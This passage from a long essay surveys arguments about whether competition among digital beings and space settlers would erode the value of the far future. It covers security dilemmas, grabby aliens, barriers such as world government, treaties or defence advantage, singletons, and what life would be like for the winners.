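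Such neighbours could fall into a security dilemma. One group arms itself in case the other attacks. The other cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and the first takes this as a threat. War can follow even if both sides want peace. Torres thinks that distance would rule out a common government and that deterrence would be unreliable, because with billions of armed species around, a victim might not know whom to punish. Defences have also often lagged behind new weapons, and a short period of weakness could be fatal.

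Suppose a being thinks there is a chance q that its neighbour will one day destroy it. If it strikes now, it has a chance w of removing the danger completely, but it will lose everything if the strike fails. Striking is safer if q is greater than 1 − w, the chance that the strike fails. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, q only has to exceed 10 per cent. If the neighbour has hidden backups that would survive nine strikes out of ten, q has to exceed 90 per cent. The neighbour can make the same calculation, and a being that realises this has reason to be more afraid.

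In the world Torres describes, those who attack first might outlive those who trust others. The attackers would count among Karnofsky's "most aggressive" without being ambitious.

The arguments in Ćirković's reply to Torres vary in strength. He says that human aggression comes from natural selection, and that beings who have left biology behind should leave aggression behind too. This is weak against Karnofsky's claim that competition among digital beings would produce a new selection pressure. Ćirković even relies on such a pressure elsewhere in the paper. He expects an AI that wants to build as many spaceships as possible to easily defeat one that wants paperclips, and to fill the universe with its own values.

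Ćirković is more persuasive about weapons. Torres wrote about weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković estimates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take at least the energy released by converting more than 3,000 suns completely into energy. Even then, the stars would take tens or hundreds of millions of years to disperse. An attacker could kill a galaxy's inhabitants with much less energy, but would still have to reach every system they live in.

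Ćirković also argues that people who become very different from one another would be more dangerous to each other on Earth than in space. Enemies within the solar system are close at hand and messages take only minutes or hours, whereas an aggressor would struggle to reach anyone across thousands of light years. *Space settlement and the time of perils* cites critics of the idea that trade brings peace, who say that trade also gives states something to fight about. Countries as remote from each other as Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war. Star systems that exchange little would likewise have few quarrels, although the ability to do harm is enough to create a security dilemma.

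Fanatics might attack without hope of material gain. Ćirković thinks this improbable because they could spread their beliefs much more easily by radio signals or self-reproducing software than by force. He compares this with modern religion, which relies on television preachers rather than crusades. The comparison is less reassuring for digital beings than he suggests, because attackers could conquer a system without moving any mass if they sent a signal that rewrote the minds receiving it. Distance would offer no protection. Ćirković expects defences against harmful ideas to improve enormously, as they have against computer viruses. If they do not, selection could favour this kind of aggression, which the calculations about fleets and stopping distances leave out.

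### Meeting civilisations from elsewhere

All these arguments concern beings whose ancestors came from Earth. In 2021 Hanson and three co-authors published a model of "grabby" aliens, meaning civilisations that expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there.

The model is meant to explain why humanity seems to have appeared strangely early. If life must pass several very unlikely steps to become intelligent, its chance of having done so rises steeply with time. With six such steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance by 64. Most civilisations should therefore appear long after today, around stars that last much longer than the Sun. Grabby aliens would explain our early arrival, because new civilisations can arise only before the aliens fill the universe. If the aliens travelled at a large fraction of light speed, they would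 arrive soon after their light, so we would not see them coming.

Hanson and his co-authors estimated that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. On these figures, a race to settle the Milky Way would be over long before any aliens arrived, since light crosses it in about 100,000 years. Aliens would therefore be unlikely to affect which of our descendants filled the galaxy, though they might later take it from them.

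A difference in technology, Ćirković's exception to the defence advantage, could matter in such a meeting. It would be most dangerous for a civilisation that was still young or had chosen to stay on one planet. Ćirković uses this to argue against Torres. If terrible weapons and aggressive neighbours are as likely as Torres fears, a humanity that stayed at home would be an easy target for aliens. But if technology stops improving after about a million years, as Hanson assumes, two civilisations that had each expanded for hundreds of millions of years would have nearly equal technology. Their newest colonies would meet first, and on Hanson's account these are the hardest to defend. Attack might then be worthwhile along the border but not deep inside either territory.

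A civilisation that had suppressed its own pure expanders could be at a disadvantage when it met another, because it might have claimed less space or be worse at war. If defence had a strong advantage over attack, the civilisation could keep what it held and lose only the space it had been too slow to reach. Otherwise, a less restrained civilisation might eventually defeat it. Some people suspect that distance would not protect anyone completely, because civilisations that can never exchange a signal could still predict each other's behaviour and shape their threats accordingly. The 80 per cent estimate does not cover such conflicts.

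There may be no other civilisation within our descendants' reach. Ćirković thinks recent astrobiology gives cautious support to the view that life and intelligence are fairly common, but others find the grabby-aliens model too elaborate and prefer a simpler explanation for the empty sky, that life is extremely rare and the universe is extremely large. If they are right, our descendants might be able to hold back their own pure expanders without exposing themselves to conquest from outside.

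## Whether agreement or government could hold competition back

A strong defence lets the owners of a star system keep it, but does not stop anyone from copying themselves faster or reaching empty stars first. To slow this competition, digital beings would have to agree on limits or obey a government that imposed them. Assadi names three barriers that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a strong defence advantage.

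He counts some competition as a choice. Societies deliberately set up the contests in which businesses compete for customers and politicians for votes, whereas nobody sets the terms of competition in an evolutionary future. He also counts a compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied as a choice, provided the leading powers might have agreed to it beforehand.

### Three barriers and a lower bound

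Unlike the other two barriers, defence lets a society ignore competition without ending it. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of space will isolate groups of galaxies from one another even more thoroughly.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three barriers are missing, its probability cannot be lower than the probability that all three are missing. Assadi writes this as:

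P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defence advantage, given neither of the others)

He does not argue for particular figures. As an illustration, if each factor were 0.5, the lower bound would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent with three equal factors, a person would have to be nearly 80 per cent confident in each barrier in turn. He argues that dismissing the possibility requires quite confident beliefs about the distant future.

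The word "given" in the formula matters because whatever prevents a world government may also prevent agreements. Rivals who can hide weapons from each other, for example, will find it difficult to establish either. If the lack of a world government raised the second factor to 0.8, the lower bound would rise to 20 per cent.

The true probability could be higher than the bound because a barrier can exist and still fail. A world government might never try to restrain competition, or it might last a million years and then break up into rival states. If a fifth of the barriers failed and nothing replaced them, the original 12.5 per cent would rise to 30 per cent. Extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI would prevent an evolutionary future, so Assadi multiplies the probability by the chance of avoiding both. If there is a 10 per cent chance that either happens, the 30 per cent falls to 27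 per cent.

But the assumption behind the bound is open to doubt. Even if all three barriers were missing, selection might have little effect if copying were exact or if settlement took only two or three generations. An evolutionary future is also a broader idea than Karnofsky's prediction, because it would include a galaxy that competition had filled with docile workers.

### How a world government might form

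Assadi adapts Max Weber's definition of a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence. A world government would hold that monopoly everywhere humans or their successors live, including in space. It could ban practices that win competitions but nobody wants, and require useful ones that would otherwise lose.

National elites might hand over power gradually. Very different countries already have similar rules on human cloning, although no world body requires it. But existing international organisations mostly lack the power to compel countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is building weapons, but it cannot make the country stop. A new religion or ideology might do more to unite people. In 600 AD, someone wondering who would unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably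 have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and failed to foresee the rise of Islam.

A world government could also come from conquest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A similar acceleration in one country's growth could raise its share from 15 per cent to, say, 95 per cent, which might let it conquer the rest unless several countries accelerated together. A country might also conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals if it were the only nuclear power that could block missiles.

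The better defence works, the larger the lead a conqueror needs. A strong defence advantage, one of the three barriers, therefore makes a world government by conquest less likely.

### Why rational powers fail to agree

Groups sometimes manage a shared resource without any government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, and the fishers watched for cheats themselves, since they could see who was in the wrong spot. Countries have also cooperated to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Cheating would be harder to monitor between stars, because a civilisation 100 light years from its neighbour sees what the neighbour was doing a century ago.

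Better judgement would prevent some failures. The leaders who started the First World War might have held back if they had known how long and destructive it would be, and AI advisers could help future leaders foresee such consequences. However, even perfectly rational powers may fail to agree. Assadi, following the political scientist James Fearon, attributes this mainly to private information and the inability to make binding promises.

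Private information can lead to war even when a settlement would leave both sides better off. In an example with invented figures, two powers, A and B, dispute territory worth 100, and a war would inflict losses worth 10 on each. If both know that A would win 60 per cent of the time, A can expect 50 from a war and B can expect 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is then better for both than fighting. But if A has secret weapons and puts its chances at 85 per cent, it will demand at least 75, while B, still assuming 60 per cent, will offer at most 70. They will fight, although they could have settled if they had shared the same estimate of A's chances.

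A power that shows a rival its weapons to prove it could retaliate might help the rival counter them. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day let a power prove that it could retaliate without revealing how. Reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader is. But technology could also make deception easier, and Assadi thinks nobody should be very confident about which effect will be stronger.

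Promises can fail even when both sides know everything. If B hands over 60 units of territory, the extra resources might raise A's chance of winning a later war to 75 per cent. A could then force B down to 15 units, since B could expect no more than that from fighting at that stage. B can expect 30 units from fighting now, so it fights. A power that lets a rival launch first in return for a share of the galaxy takes the same risk, because by the time the share is due, the rival may be far too strong for anyone to make it keep its promise.

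Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries signing a climate treaty should deposit large sums, which they would lose by breaking it. Assadi suggests securing peace treaties the same way. A deposit of 15 deters a breach worth 10 only if the offender has more than a two-thirds chance of losing it. For a treaty about the galaxy, the deposit would also have to be enormous, because a successful cheat might gain billions of solar systems. Before anyone has left this one, it is all the powers have between them.

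Rivals might instead build "treaty bots" together, robots that enforce an agreement automatically. Each side would have to trust software that the other had helped to write. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write honest-looking software that would cheat in inspections under a nuclear disarmament treaty. The winning program could accept objects containing very little nuclear material as real warheads, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A stricter programming language might have prevented this trick, but the rivals could still misunderstand what their program would do.

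Assadi is not convinced by futurists who expect advanced AI systems to avoid these problems by showing each other their code and changing it to make their promises binding. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own code little better than we understand our brains. They might redesign themselves to be easier to understand, since a being that others can trust gets better deals, but he thinks it is too early to count on this.

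### Compromise between different values

Parties can agree more easily when they want different things. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider how far groups with different moral views could satisfy one another by trading.

Most people might be content with a pleasant society throughout the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly all it hoped for. Groups could also trade if one of them preferred nearby stars, cared more about the near future, or was more willing to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens might already hold. Sometimes the same resources can serve two goals. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they can create beings who have both.

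MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make such trades much easier by reducing the effort of negotiating and making contracts reliably binding. They are less hopeful about groups that do not discount the future and always value another galaxy as much as the last. If two such groups have incompatible aims and each owns half of the galaxies, a trade can do little for either. Groups that seem alike may gain least. Two believers who both want to fill space with worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

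Compromise can achieve less after a long period of selection, because competition favours beings who always want another star. Those beings would still gain by agreeing not to waste resources on a race, but the agreement would mostly preserve the shares they already had. An agreement made before the race could include many people whose wishes are easy to satisfy.

Wealth could make competition easier or harder to hold back. Assadi cites an argument by Ben Garfinkel that prosperity makes war less attractive. Prosperity increases what a victor can take, but it also makes people more satisfied with what they have, and evidence about people today suggests that the second effect is stronger. The argument relies on human psychology, though, which selection could change. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very rich people, once they have satisfied their ordinary wants, will spend the rest of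 their wealth on wants that never run out. Some might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. A being that does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless a being that does care gives up some of its resources. If bad outcomes matter more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the gains from trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it is not obvious that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

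They also say an evolutionary future could prevent a very good outcome even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. Trade needs someone or something to enforce agreements, so it cannot replace the barriers. After considering arguments of this kind, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1 per cent.

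### What a singleton would have to control

A singleton could hold the parties to an agreement. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

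A singleton could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship, or an AI that guarantees security and otherwise leaves people alone. It could also be a moral code that requires followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough beings followed the code, the rest might find it worthwhile to join. Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points out that human organisation has grown from small bands to states and international bodies, and that technologies such as surveillance and lie detection could make central control easier, although encryption could make it harder.

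To hold back selection among digital beings, a singleton would have to control copying, the design of new minds, and launches to other stars. If it did not control copying, the fastest-growing lineage would come to outnumber the rest. A tax might be enough, without a ban. In the earlier example of lineages growing at 11 and 10 per cent a year, a tax that took one percentage point from the faster lineage's growth would keep their shares fixed. Bostrom describes this as reshaping the fitness function, the relation between a being's traits and its success in multiplying. The singleton would also have to watch for beings that multiplied by avoiding the tax.

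Limits on copying would not stop somebody from editing a mind to care only about expansion, so the singleton would also have to supervise the design of new minds. If a spacecraft escaped its control, those aboard could found a society without either restriction.

Slow launches might be hard to detect. Sending off a 30-gram machine at 1 per cent of the speed of light takes at least the energy released by about 32 tonnes of TNT. At half the speed of light, the figure rises to 100,000 tonnes, which would be difficult to hide. A rebel could therefore leave quietly by travelling slowly, but a faster craft could then catch it.

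### How long the centre could punish rebels

Hanson argues that a central power can control settlers only for a limited time after competitive interstellar settlement first becomes feasible. As long as the region around Earth is growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks the rules. This advantage disappears when growth and innovation slow. Once enough settlers with different aims are far enough away and still moving fast, no threat or reward from the centre can affect what they do at the frontier.

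The importance of the centre's technological lead can be calculated for a case in which rogue settlers average half the speed of light, including stops, and a police fleet leaves 100 years after them.

| Fleet's speed (fraction of light speed) | Distance at which it catches the rogues (light years) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 300 |
| 0.51 | 2,550 |
| 0.5 | Never |

If the rogues found new colonies every 100 light years, they will have done so once before the fastest fleet reaches them, or 25 times if the fleet is only slightly faster than they are.

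A government fleet sent against rogues would have to defeat them. If defence has a strong advantage, the rogues can hold any system they have had time to develop, because the technology that protects peaceful owners from competitors also protects rogues from the government. A singleton that relies on force would therefore do best while defence is weak, or before anyone has settled anywhere.

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson imagines that within a few centuries a strong world government will be managing economic competition, population growth and value drift. He expects its rulers to see that independent colonies could undo all of this. The colonies' populations could explode, their values could change, and their industries could outcompete those at home. The government could not easily supervise them, because approval for each decision would take years to arrive, and including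 distant colonists in government as equals would slow it down dramatically. Even one colony that escaped and kept expanding could negate the government's success with all the others. Hanson therefore thinks the rulers may ban settlement beyond a manageable distance.

A reader of the post doubted that such a ban could last. The reader wrote that North Korea has the strictest emigration controls in the world, yet thousands of people escape every year, and that a ban on settlement would have to prevent every escape forever.

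A temporary ban on launches would be less demanding. While everyone lives in one solar system, a government can quickly reach and punish offenders. Hanson and his co-authors expect our descendants to meet aliens in 200 million years at the earliest, so waiting 1,000 years before the first launch would use up very little of that time. The powers could spend the delay negotiating a division of the galaxy. But a government able to prevent every launch for 1,000 years could probably continue for much longer, and might not want to stop.

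### Rules built into every seed

A government could also build its rules into every seed before launch, so that the rules would work without messages from the centre. Hanson describes an extreme version, in which a stable central government ensures for a million years that all colonists have nearly the same personality, and each colonist works to prevent wider variation in its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self. If this personality preferred slow settlement, the colonists would settle the galaxy slowly.

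Rules built into every seed would overcome the problem of distance, because each colony would enforce them on itself. But every power able to launch would have to accept the rules before any seed was launched, since a single earlier seed without them could start an unrestrained lineage. Each power would also have to check that its rivals' seeds contained the rules. The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, suggests how difficult this could be. Error correction could preserve the wording of the rules, but colonists would still have to interpret it.

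The rules would also need a response to colonies that broke them. If law-abiding colonists keep advancing at 0.25 of light speed while one lineage switches to 0.286, the fastest speed in the earlier short-hop example, the offender will be about 3,600 light years ahead after 100,000 years. The rules could instead require everyone to match an offender's speed. The response could take a whole generation of 350 years, because seeds already in flight might be unable to accelerate. By then, the offender would be about 12 light years ahead, but its lead would stop growing once its neighbours matched its speed.

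Most ambitious beings would have little reason to cheat for such a small gain, particularly if cheating started a race that wasted everyone's resources. A pure expander would not mind the race. The rules might therefore hold among colonists who want resources for other purposes, but only if they also kept pure expanders from arising.

### What it would cost to suppress competition

Keeping pure expanders from arising means acting against beings before they have harmed anyone, and the authorities would make mistakes. If one new mind in a million would become a pure expander, a test might detect 99.9 per cent of those and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of the others. It would then flag about 1,000 harmless minds for each dangerous one it found. Among a trillion new minds, it would also miss about 1,000 pure expanders. A government that feared even one escape would be tempted to lower its standard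 of proof, and could use the same powers against ordinary opponents.

Bostrom notes that when a single state ruins its economy, other states may overtake it, its people may leave, and better-run societies give reformers a model. A bad singleton would remove all these protections, because no society would exist outside it. Assadi quotes a similar warning from Bryan Caplan that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make it more secure, because rulers can follow the rule "Avoid all change" more easily than they can work out which changes threaten them.

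Bostrom suggests that a well-meaning singleton might reduce these dangers by keeping many different societies within it. It would have to give them enough freedom to try new things while preventing any one from outgrowing the rest. If it limited growth too strictly, it could become like a guild that keeps newcomers out to protect its members, and there would be much less discovery and experiment.

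Hanson doubts that such a government would stay competent. Assadi reports that Hanson compares it with ageing organisms, firms, legal systems and software, all of which tend to "rot". Competitors normally replace those that decay, but a world government would have none. It might suppress every alternative for a million years and then fail anyway. A ban on expansion would also leave it weaker against any aliens it met, but Hanson suspects that rulers with more immediate worries would care little about a meeting perhaps a billion years away.

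Assadi also questions whether deliberate efforts would make much difference. He measures tractability as the chance of a bad outcome if nobody acts, minus the chance if people try to prevent it. Those most worried about competition tend to believe that decision-makers have little influence over history. If they are right, this difference may be small. A campaign might reduce the chance of a bad evolutionary future from 30 to 29 per cent while raising the chance of a permanent tyranny by 5 percentage points.

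For this reason he urges great caution about promoting a world government, and suggests that agreements among many powers may be more promising. If a treaty fails, several governments remain and can try to negotiate another.

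## What life among the winners would be like

Whether restraining competition is worth the risk of tyranny depends partly on how bad the results of unrestrained competition would be for the beings living with them. Karnofsky wrote that the winners might "do little else but strive for resources". This description leaves open whether they would enjoy striving or feel anything at all.

### Work without play, and work without minds

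In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued against the belief that evolution leads to ever more worthwhile forms of life. He described two futures in which digital beings grow more capable while losing what makes life worth living.

In one of them, the winners give up everything except work. People enjoy games, jokes, art and friendship for their own sake, and these tastes helped our ancestors survive and have children, but they may not stay useful. If one lineage keeps spending a tenth of its gains on music, as in the earlier example, and another starts out equal but spends nothing on music, the second will outnumber the first by about 20,000 to one after 10,000 years. Bostrom imagined the survivors doing dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

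These workers are still conscious. In his other future, the "mindless outsourcers", even that disappears:

1. Scanned humans become software and copy themselves.
2. Engineers learn to separate a mind's abilities, such as arithmetic and language, and to connect them to abilities taken from other minds.
3. Abilities that follow a common standard work with more partners, so they sell better.
4. A being stops doing its own arithmetic because a specialist does it for less. Later it buys in its language, and eventually its decisions about how to run its life.
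5. Beings who insist on doing their own thinking resemble people who knit their own cardigans. They use more resources for the same result, and they lose ground.
6. In the end no complete minds remain, only specialised parts that trade with one another.

If neither the parts nor the whole is conscious, such a civilisation could have science and industry far beyond ours with nobody to experience them. Bostrom later compared it to a "Disneyland without children".

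The argument assumes that engineers can separate and standardise mental abilities. A mathematics module might work well only with the language module that developed alongside it, and then whole minds would outcompete collections of parts. Bostrom accepted this possibility but saw no strong reason to rely on it, because the human mind may be efficient only for something built from neurons. He also assumed that a system can be complex and intelligent without being conscious.

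Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, lists human limits that might prevent such a future, including our inability to outsource our thinking or to build superintelligent machines. He doubts that regulation could preserve the second limit, because companies keep investing in AI that automates more work. He compares AI systems that have no duty to respect human life and property with "Spiegelman's monsters". In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman let the genetic material of a virus copy itself in test tubes that supplied everything it needed. By the 74th transfer to a fresh tube, it had lost 83 per cent of its length, because shorter strands copied faster.

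The strands could lose so much because copying was all they had to do. Colonists racing for stars would face a much harder task.

### Which good things might survive

Even a pure expander has to build spacecraft, solve unfamiliar problems and outwit its rivals. A simple self-copying machine might strip a few undefended galaxies, but it would probably lose to anything that could plan. Competition would therefore keep rewarding intelligence and knowledge. Whether a world of pure expanders had any value would depend on which other good things come with intelligence and knowledge.

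A general reason for pessimism is that two qualities that usually occur together tend to separate when strong selection acts on only one of them. For example, breeders who selected chickens for rapid growth produced many birds that struggle to walk.

Of the things we value, consciousness may be the most likely to survive. Some people think any capable mind is conscious if it models itself and the world and can examine its own states. If so, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing useful abilities. But nobody understands consciousness well enough to be sure, and the argument may not apply to Bostrom's outsourcers, because a module that only does arithmetic needs no model of itself. If consciousness takes even slightly more computing than some unconscious way of doing the same work, selection would favour the unconscious way.

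The winners seem less certain to feel pleasure. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, and beings that cared only about expanding would still often get what they wanted. But a chess program pursues victory without apparently enjoying it, and fear or pain might motivate a conscious worker just as well as pleasure.

Missiles and factories do their jobs well, but few people would want to fill a galaxy with them. This weakens the hope, which some people hold, that beauty will survive because it is only good design, as with a gazelle, whose beautiful shape comes largely from escaping predators. Bostrom considered whether music and humour might survive as ways for digital beings to impress one another. Both may have evolved partly as displays that are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail. But digital beings might be able to prove their abilities directly by opening their records or code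 to inspection, and any displays that did survive could be mere waste, like buying an enormous yacht.

Competition can reward friendship and cooperation, as Hanson's cooperating threads of colonists suggest. But it mainly rewards kindness towards those who can return a favour or take revenge, so beings too weak to do either would have little protection. Markets similarly reward firms for giving people what they want only if those people can pay. A galaxy of unconscious agents could have a thriving trade in goods such as staples and paperclips without benefiting anyone.

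A competitive world might at least be more varied than one full of identical paperclips. New strategies could keep appearing and others could evolve to exploit them, as in an ecosystem. In Hanson's model, this variety is more plausible behind the leading edge, because the colonists at the front all end up with nearly the same strategy.

Competition might also produce good things that nobody has thought of yet, though any particular one is unlikely to arise by accident. Even if many did, there would still be war. A world of pure expanders might then resemble wild nature, which some people find magnificent and others find mostly cruel.

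### Whether hard work would be miserable

Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against assuming that simulated workers would feel the same way. How happy people are today is a little more relevant, and they are usually fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in worldwide surveys. But digital workers' moods would be easy to adjust with the equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. If investors owned the workers, the investors would choose whichever mood was most productive.

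Nobody knows which mood that would be. Cheerfulness may have spread among humans because it made them popular, and it might be useless to a worker whom nobody needs to like. Joyful workers might also be more easily distracted than anxious ones who think only about avoiding mistakes. Bostrom argues that a world of copied workers could be far worse than any poor society of the past, and that we have no strong evidence that it would not be, though he does not predict that the workers would suffer.

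Hanson is less worried, though he expects life at the frontier to be as tough as it is for most wild animals, and as it was for most people in history, who lived near subsistence. He thinks the colonists "can still find value, nobility, and happiness", because a hard life would be normal to them. They might build group identities around differences in strategy that we would barely notice, and argue over whether a neighbour's success came from skill or luck. Those closest to the leading edge would have the highest status.

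History gives some support to the hope that life under hard competition could still be good, since people who could barely feed themselves still sang, worshipped and fell in love. But they had inherited the feelings that made this possible, and nobody could edit those feelings to make people work harder. In Hanson's upload economy, the lineages that copied themselves most would be those that found even a hard life worth having, which is a further reason for hope. A strong fear of death, though, could lead a being to make the same choices as a love of life.

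Most seeds launched from Hanson's frontier would also fail. In the earlier short-hop example, only one in 1,024 survived to found a colony. If every seed carried a mind that was awake, nearly all the lives that began at the leading edge would end between stars. Switching the minds off during the flight would prevent the suffering. The travellers might also care less about being lost if copies of them survived elsewhere.

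Hanson can imagine both better and worse futures than this one, so whether it attracts him depends on what else is realistically possible. He says he is neither praising it nor warning against it.

### Writers who welcome the winners

Some writers think selection for power or intelligence is good in itself. The British philosopher Nick Land accepts the label "Social Darwinist" for his political movement. He argues that everything people value, including their own minds, came from a very long process in which most living things failed and died, and he expects decay wherever selection weakens.

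Land also rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes him describing it as the claim that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence". He points out that even people who accept the thesis agree that certain drives, described by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, are useful to nearly every intelligent agent, such as protecting itself and gaining resources. Land believes nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating a useful drive of this kind. He thinks a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence would outcompete any mind held back by another goal.

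If he is right, the winners would want above all to think better. Those who share his enthusiasm say that a universe of paperclips would be dead, whereas growing intelligence could keep creating new things to value. This future is more attractive than Karnofsky's picture of endless striving for resources, although minds that wanted more intelligence would presumably need a lot of resources too.

One reply is that a paperclip maximizer can also improve its intelligence, since a smarter mind makes more paperclips. Its goal would limit it only in the ways that any goal besides growth might.

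The main objection, which would hold even if Land's prediction were correct, is that the origin of our values does not determine what we should value now. People like sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive, but they can enjoy a dessert without caring about survival. Similarly, even if our capacity for love came from selection, we could still oppose further selection that would remove it.

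Land dismisses the worry that humanity would be doomed, treating it as an expression of fear rather than an argument. *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a deliberately polemical reply, argues that positions like his make themselves immune to reasons. The objection has some force, since no fact about the winners' lives could count against them if whatever wins is best simply because it won.

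Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, was hopeful for religious reasons. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he argued that evolution leads to greater complexity and, with it, greater consciousness. He believed it would end at an "Omega Point", where minds unite in love. He admitted that a collision in space could in theory destroy humanity first, but was sure this would not happen, because evolution had to reach its goal.

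If Teilhard is right, competition among digital beings should eventually produce more consciousness and more love. But his prediction rests on his belief about where history is heading, and chance events can change its course, as the asteroid that wiped out most of the dinosaurs did. Complexity could also grow without consciousness, although Teilhard linked the two. The society of Bostrom's outsourcers would keep growing more complex after the last conscious mind had gone.

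### Life behind the frontier

The pressure to give up play is strongest at the leading edge, but hardly anyone would live there. In the short-hop example, a colony spends 150 years at an oasis before it launches its seeds. If some members stay and their descendants live there for 10 billion years, the system is at the leading edge for only about one 67-millionth of its inhabited history. Even if every colonist at the leading edge were miserable, their lives would be a tiny fraction of all the lives lived.

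At first, the beings who stayed can spend as much time on music as they like, but unrestricted copying would end this. At 1 per cent growth a year, one being has 10^20 descendants after about 4,600 years. Once the system is full, those who spend time on music again lose ground to those who only work, and Bostrom's argument applies in full.

If a star system's owners limit copying and defence needs few resources, faster-growing neighbours cannot take the system, and its inhabitants could go on playing for as long as their star lasts. Bostrom distinguished types that shrink in absolute terms from types that only become a smaller share of the total. Suppose playful beings hold 1,000 star systems and their rivals settle another billion. The playful beings now own about a millionth of the total, but they can live as they did before.

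### When an unchosen future is a loss

Almost nobody would have chosen an evolutionary future, but as Assadi defines it, it could still turn out to be worth choosing. He points out that evolution produced much of today's world, which contains many good things, so what is good and what spreads may be somewhat connected. But fitness and goodness are different properties, and he thinks it would be strange to assume that they match perfectly.

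The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the danger that competition will permanently and drastically reduce how good humanity's future can be. Assadi says such a loss could count as an existential catastrophe even if the future were still good overall. Suppose today's world is worth 1, a competitive galaxy would be worth 1,000, and the best galaxy within our power would be worth a million. The competitive galaxy would be 1,000 times better than today's world but would still lose 99.9 per cent of the possible value. It could even have negative value if most of its inhabitants suffered.

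Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be, and notes that writers disagree. The harm would also depend on how long any loss lasted. Farming societies replaced foragers, but industry later transformed those societies and in many countries eventually made people much healthier than early farmers had been. If technology one day stops improving, there may be no later revolution to rescue the losers of a galactic competition or improve the lives of its winners.
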